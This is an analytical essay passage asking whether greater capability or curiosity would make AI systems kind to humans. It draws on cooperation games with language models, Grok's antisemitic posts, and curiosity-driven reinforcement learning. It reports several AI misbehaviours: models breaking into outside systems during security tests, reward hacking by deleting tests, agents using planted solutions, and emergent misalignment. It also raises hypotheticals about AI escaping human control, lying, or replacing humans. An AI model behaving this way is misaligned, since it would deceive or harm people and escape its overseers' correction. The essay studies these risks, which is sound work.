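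But this later training doesn't always make models more cooperative. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven small models at three stages: after learning from text, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the second- and third-stage versions cooperated less on average than the first-stage version in all six games with a yes-or-no choice. In a game where a player pays to benefit two others, the cooperation rate was about 54% at the first stage, 14% at the second and 10% at the third.

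The original models were not necessarily kinder. Their rate in that game stayed at about 54% even when the researchers cut the benefit to others by more than half, which looks more like insensitivity to the rules than generosity. Helping a user is also different from being generous to another player. A model that has learned to help users may answer a question about a game by finding the choice that earns the most points.

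Instructions and context also change behaviour. Kumar's team found that prompting models to consider what other players were thinking moved them towards the group's best choice more than half as much as a tenfold increase in size did. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models were told how similar the other players were to them. With this information, Claude stopped cooperating altogether in a public goods game, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates, once the similarity reached 60%. A single cooperation rate is therefore a poor description of a model's character.

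Developers' own assessments have the same confounder. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any of its earlier models and appeared to be the best aligned, meaning that it best followed its developers' intentions. But Anthropic had also trained it to have a good character. According to a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, its traits in typical conversations closely follow the goals in Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Its good conduct therefore shows that such training can work on a very capable model, but reveals little about how the model would behave without that training.

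According to the same passage, Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest alignment risk of any model the company has released, partly because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that the systems were real.

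### Grok's posts in July 2025

xAI presents Grok as a truth-seeking AI, so its behavior may offer a test of Musk's claim. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, adds that Grok endorsed violence against Jews and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

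xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update to code outside the language model itself. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, the company said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update also made Grok draw on users' posts even when these were extremist. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company removed the code and published its new instructions.

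This explanation fits the sudden start of the posts, but it comes from the company responsible. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. Even by xAI's account, a few sentences of instructions and some hateful posts were enough to override any good conduct Grok had learned.

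That is evidence that Grok was not reliably kind, but it is hardly evidence about curiosity. While deleting the posts, xAI said it "is training only truth-seeking" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025), but nobody has shown that Grok was trained to be curious in any measurable sense. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are also false, so a defender of Musk's claim can say that Grok failed to seek the truth before it failed to be kind. By the same reasoning, xAI can't cite Grok's good behaviour at other times to support the claim.

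Researchers have only begun to measure curiosity in language models, by examining the questions models ask. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) uses a "curiosity rate", based on whether a reply contains at least one question that seeks information. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) distinguishes curious questions from other questions in conversation. A model could do well on either measure because its developers rewarded it for keeping users talking, even if it would do nothing to find the answers.

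## Whether the human findings carry over to AI

Developers train AI systems to be helpful, so tests of those systems reveal little about what capability or curiosity would do by itself. Studies of people don't have that problem, but it takes several steps to get from them to a conclusion about AI:

1. People who know more, or are more curious, treat others better.
2. Their knowledge or curiosity causes this, and not something else that goes with it.
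3. The knowledge or curiosity works through something an AI would also have.
4. The effect continues far beyond the human range of ability.
5. So a very knowledgeable or curious AI will treat humans well.

Step 1 holds for only some kinds of conduct. Able Swedes gave to charity more often, but the reflective students in Rome gave less when giving cost them money. Step 2 has weaker support, since the Swedish school reform gave pupils more education without making them more generous. Even if both steps held, steps 3 and 4 could still fail.

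### What people have in common

Nearly everyone in these studies has evolved social emotions such as sympathy, guilt and shame. Nearly everyone also spent a long childhood in other people's care, still depends on others for food, work and company, and expects punishment for serious cruelty. Because the participants differ so little in these respects, comparing them can't show how much their kindness depends on what they share. Knowledge or curiosity might make people kinder only when these conditions are present, so the same effect might not appear in an AI that lacks them.

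The effects of ability can depend on people's circumstances. In the British survey, the link between ability and trust was about half as strong among people who had grown up in disadvantage. AI systems differ from people even more, since they have no childhood at all, so such a link might be absent or reversed in them.

An AI might lack all of this background. It needs no company, and its developers can punish it only in the sense that they can retrain it or switch it off. Musk doubts that they will always be able to do either. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩！* (2026) reports that he told Walter Isaacson in an interview that it was hard to imagine humans controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than their own. If he is right, such an AI would be like a player whose partner can't retaliate, the situation in which clever people had the least reason to cooperate.

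Step 4 requires extrapolating far beyond the human range, where no study of people can provide data. Trends often stop outside the observed range. A ten-year-old growing six centimetres a year would be more than four metres tall at 60 if that rate continued.

### Ability and concern in a worked example

An invented example shows how ability could make some agents kinder and others less kind. An agent can share something at a cost of 2 to itself, which gives somebody else 6. It counts the other's gain at *w* times its own, so sharing is worth 6*w* − 2 to it. The chance that it shares is

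1/(1 + e^(−*k*(6*w* − 2))),

where *k* stands for ability, meaning how reliably the agent picks the option it prefers. When *k* is 0, it might as well toss a coin.

| Weight on the other's gain (*w*) | Value of sharing to the agent | Chance of sharing, low ability (*k* = 0.5) | Chance of sharing, high ability (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 95% |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | 33% | 1.5% |

Greater ability amplifies an agent's existing concern for others. As its ability grows, an agent shares more if it gives another's gain more than a third of the weight it gives its own, and shares less if it gives the other's gain less weight than that.

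If 80% of a population have a *w* of 0.5 and the rest have a *w* of 0.1, researchers would find that 56% of the less able people and 77% of the more able people share. Ability would go with sharing in that population, but researchers who expected the same of an able agent with a *w* of 0.1 would be badly wrong.

The formula also reproduces the pattern in Rome. If an agent gives up nothing by sharing, even one with a *w* of 0.1 shares more often as its ability rises, from 57% to 86% of the time. If the other party will give 3 in return, the able agent with little concern shares 99% of the time. While it expects that return, it is hard to tell from an agent that cares. Once it no longer needs anything from the other party, it shares only 1.5% of the time.

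All of this assumes that ability leaves *w* unchanged, and people who think that knowledge brings moral insight reject that assumption. Musk's argument about curiosity doesn't depend on *w*, because a curious agent might help people flourish just to see what they do next. Whether a curious machine would do this depends on what "curious" means for a machine.

### Curiosity as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward, such as points in a game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, took the points away and rewarded surprise instead. A predictor guesses what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent's reward is

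*r* = −log *p*(next observation | current observation, action),

where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. An outcome that the predictor was sure of earns nothing, and the result of a fair coin toss earns 0.69. In practice, Burda's team used the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, after compressing the images on the screen into a shorter description.

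*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for encountering things they failed to predict. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though it got no reward for scoring. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

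This looks like self-preservation and teamwork, and it somewhat supports Musk's idea that good behaviour can follow from curiosity alone. But neither *Pong* player received a reward for helping the other. They kept the ball in play because doing so produced surprises. In some other games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Rewarding surprise also has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose that pressing a button switches a television to one of 1,000 channels at random. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel only a probability of 1/1,000, so every press always earns a reward of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The agent has nothing left to learn from the television, yet each press earns about ten times as much as a coin toss.

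Burda's team tested this television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the farthest one. Without the television, agents that lacked curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though some eventually reached the reward consistently.

The usual remedy is to reward progress in place of surprise:

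*r* = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces both formulas to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Under the second formula, an agent soon stops getting any reward for watching random channels, because its predictor can't get any better at guessing them. This is harder to achieve in complicated environments, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called the problem open. The agent also gets no reward for a subject it has finished learning about, and humans could one day be such a subject.

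People have a similar weakness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people clicked through a network of images to find prizes of two, three or four Swiss francs. One part of the network moved them at random among 50 images and never led to a prize. People who had found only the two-franc prize kept going back to the random part and showed no sign of tiring of it over four more rounds. Even some who had already found the four-franc prize spent time there. A model in which people seek rarely seen images predicted their choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information.

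But human curiosity also favours some subjects over others. People gossip about their neighbours, and in Wylie and Gantman's experiments they were more curious about good and bad people than about average ones. Neither formula gives extra weight to information about people. A curiosity questionnaire and a curiosity reward so measure quite different things, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

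Today's language models are arguably not curious in either sense. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, sets four conditions for a curious agent. The agent has to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what they will teach it, and retain what it has learned. A fully curious agent would also choose its own questions. Most language-model agents only vary their guesses, which doesn't meet the four conditions, though a few experimental systems meet them all.

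Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether AI agents would use complete solutions planted where they would come across them. On a set of everyday computer tasks, one model saw a notice offering the full solution in 97.5% of attempts and used it in 0.5%. On a set of programming and system tasks, three models found the solution in about 80% of attempts and used it in 37% to 50%. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of these solutions from 11% to 37%, so more thinking can make a model look more curious. But a model might leave a file named "solution" alone because it has learned not to cheat, in which case the test partly measures honesty.

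Developers who build curiosity into language models mostly use it as a means to another goal. *CURIO* (2026), for example, adds a bonus for prediction error to the reward for solving a research problem. Such systems provide little evidence about an agent whose main goal is to understand the universe, and nobody has yet built such an agent.

### Would a curious AI look after people?

Scott Alexander's remark about fruit flies summarizes a longer argument in Astral Codex Ten that an AI interested in people might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness. It could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them. The doctors at Tuskegee kept sick men untreated to make a similar comparison.

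Interest in a subject also fades once there is little left to learn. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and that once they knew, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. An agent rewarded for learning progress would move on in much the same way. To keep its interest, humanity would have to remain both unpredictable and among the best uses of its attention. Musk can reply that a society that keeps inventing things could stay interesting for a very long time, but the AI would still compare us with everything else it could study.

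Alexander doubts that curiosity would make an AI kinder to humans. An AI might learn the basic principles of human life by dissecting a few thousand people and then run simulations that use few resources. Or it might prefer to study intelligent lizard-people. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar argument and adds that an AI may not need curiosity to learn. Chess programs win without the determination that human champions need, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating.

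The best reply to the point about simulations is that a simulation is only as good as its data, so an AI that wanted the truth about people would need real people to check its simulations against. That is a reason to keep some people, but not all eight billion, and not necessarily in comfort. Musk's main reply is that keeping humanity would take very few resources. In his *Tablet* interview he added that humans have proved reliable on Earth while digital superintelligence has not, so civilisation should keep us as a backup. This gives a cautious AI a reason to preserve us that doesn't depend on curiosity, but the reason would weaken as the AI's own record of reliability grew longer.

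Musk's comparison with chimpanzees supports several conclusions. He hopes an AI will leave us alone, as people mostly leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. That requires the AI to be indifferent to us, while his main argument requires it to be fascinated by us. An indifferent AI could still harm us by taking what we need. In an earlier interview with Axios, Musk used apes as a warning, saying that humans had "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He also told *Tablet* that aliens may be ignoring us because we are too primitive, like sailors who glance at an island of chimpanzees and move on. If that guess is plausible, advanced minds may not find us very interesting.

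The chimpanzee reserves are still the best part of the comparison, because they show that a far more powerful species sometimes protects a weaker one. But curiosity about chimpanzees also led people to keep them in laboratories. The people who campaigned for the reserves generally cared what happened to the animals, so the reserves are better evidence for the value of concern than for the value of curiosity.

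Alexander's other main objection is that developers can't be sure what an AI has learned when they reward it for seeming curious. An AI could explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune and pass every test, yet want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and so prefer an empty one. Or it could value complexity by a measure that ranks random noise above humans. The agent in Burda's maze showed this problem on a small scale. Its designers wanted it to explore, but their formula also rewarded it for changing channels on a TV.

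Developers who try to train an AI to be kind face the same difficulty, and Alexander grants that it is no worse for Musk than for anyone else. But he thinks curiosity is an unusually dangerous goal to get slightly wrong. If an AI that follows orders starts dissecting people, someone can tell it to stop, but one whose only goal is learning has no reason to obey. Alexander would be happy for understanding the universe to be one of an AI's goals, as long as something else keeps people safe.

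### What AI might inherit from human writing

The strongest case for step 3 is that language models learn from human writing. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how their beliefs, feelings and actions are related. In novels, letters and advice columns, characters who come to understand someone's pain often start to care about it. A model trained on millions of such passages might pick up this common human background from text and reproduce the connection, without having had a childhood or a body.

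Alexander defends a version of this idea. He calls language models "a surprisingly good match" for an AI that reasons about morality, because they already know the concept of morality from human literature. Developers could tell a model to be moral in that sense, and then in the sense that people would endorse if they were smarter and more honest with themselves. He hopes the model might notice contradictions in our principles, as people who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery once did. He wouldn't try this first, because developers would probably get it wrong. Since developers would instruct the model to be moral, he isn't relying on knowledge alone to motivate it.

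There is some evidence that models inherit links between traits. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. People would also expect someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software to be unpleasant in other ways, but wouldn't expect this of a teacher who writes the same code for a lesson. If models link bad traits together, they may link good ones too. But the experiment changed the model's conduct, not its understanding, so it doesn't show that a model that understands people better will care about them more.

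Results from games with language models are harder to interpret. One ordinary model contributed about as much to a public good as people do. But some small models did not contribute less when the benefit to others was cut, so they may have learned how often people in stories cooperate without learning why.

Human writing also includes many people who understand others well and use that understanding against them. A model that can continue a saint's letters can also continue a swindler's, which it can do well only with insight into the victim. In 虎嗅网's translation of the Isaacson interview, Musk worries that a superintelligence might absorb a hostile attitude if its sources are full of stories in which machines wake up and destroy humanity. His worry assumes that attitudes pass from text to AI, so it supports the idea that AI inherits attitudes from human writing, but casts doubt on whether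 we would like the result.

Later training may also weaken whatever a model inherits. Patel told Musk that much of the computation now goes into rewarding models for solving problems, and that a model can earn these rewards by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its program is supposed to pass. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to us. An engineer who knows exactly why an engine will fail, for example, is in the best position to hide the problem.

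The human link between understanding and concern seems weak, since openness correlates only slightly with generosity in games, and ability only slightly with charitable giving. A model that inherited this link in full would therefore gain little concern from greater understanding. It would be more useful for a model to inherit the ordinary decency that most people have whatever their ability, which would correspond to a higher *w* in the worked example. Researchers could test for this inheritance by training otherwise identical models on text with and without passages in which people show sympathy, then comparing how the models treat others.

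### If there are moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, just as claims about prime numbers are. If they are right, an AI might discover those truths by reasoning, without human emotions or human text. Step 3 would then have support that doesn't depend on AI resembling people.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that reason can grasp that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. Critics of moral realism reply that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive, so we would hold them whether or not they were true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this explains why we love our children but not why anyone believes in equal concern for strangers, which evolution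 should have discouraged. They conclude that this belief comes from reason. If so, a reasoner with a different history, such as an AI, could arrive at it too.

Another explanation is that the belief in equal concern comes from two traits evolution gave us, sympathy for those near us and a habit of demanding consistency. An AI that demanded consistency but had no sympathy might meet that demand by caring about nobody. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by studying humans, because every philosopher who has endorsed equal concern had both traits.

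Discovering a moral truth would also have to change what the AI does. The ethics professors are the closest human comparison, and their stricter opinions rarely came with better conduct. A realist can say that appetite, habit and their colleagues' behavior distracted them, and that an AI might not have these distractions. But an AI might also lack the desire to do what is right.

An AI that found the moral truth and acted on it would not necessarily be kind to humans in particular. If the truth is that everyone's happiness counts equally, and the AI could use the resources that support one person to support a thousand happier artificial minds, it might conclude that it ought to replace us.
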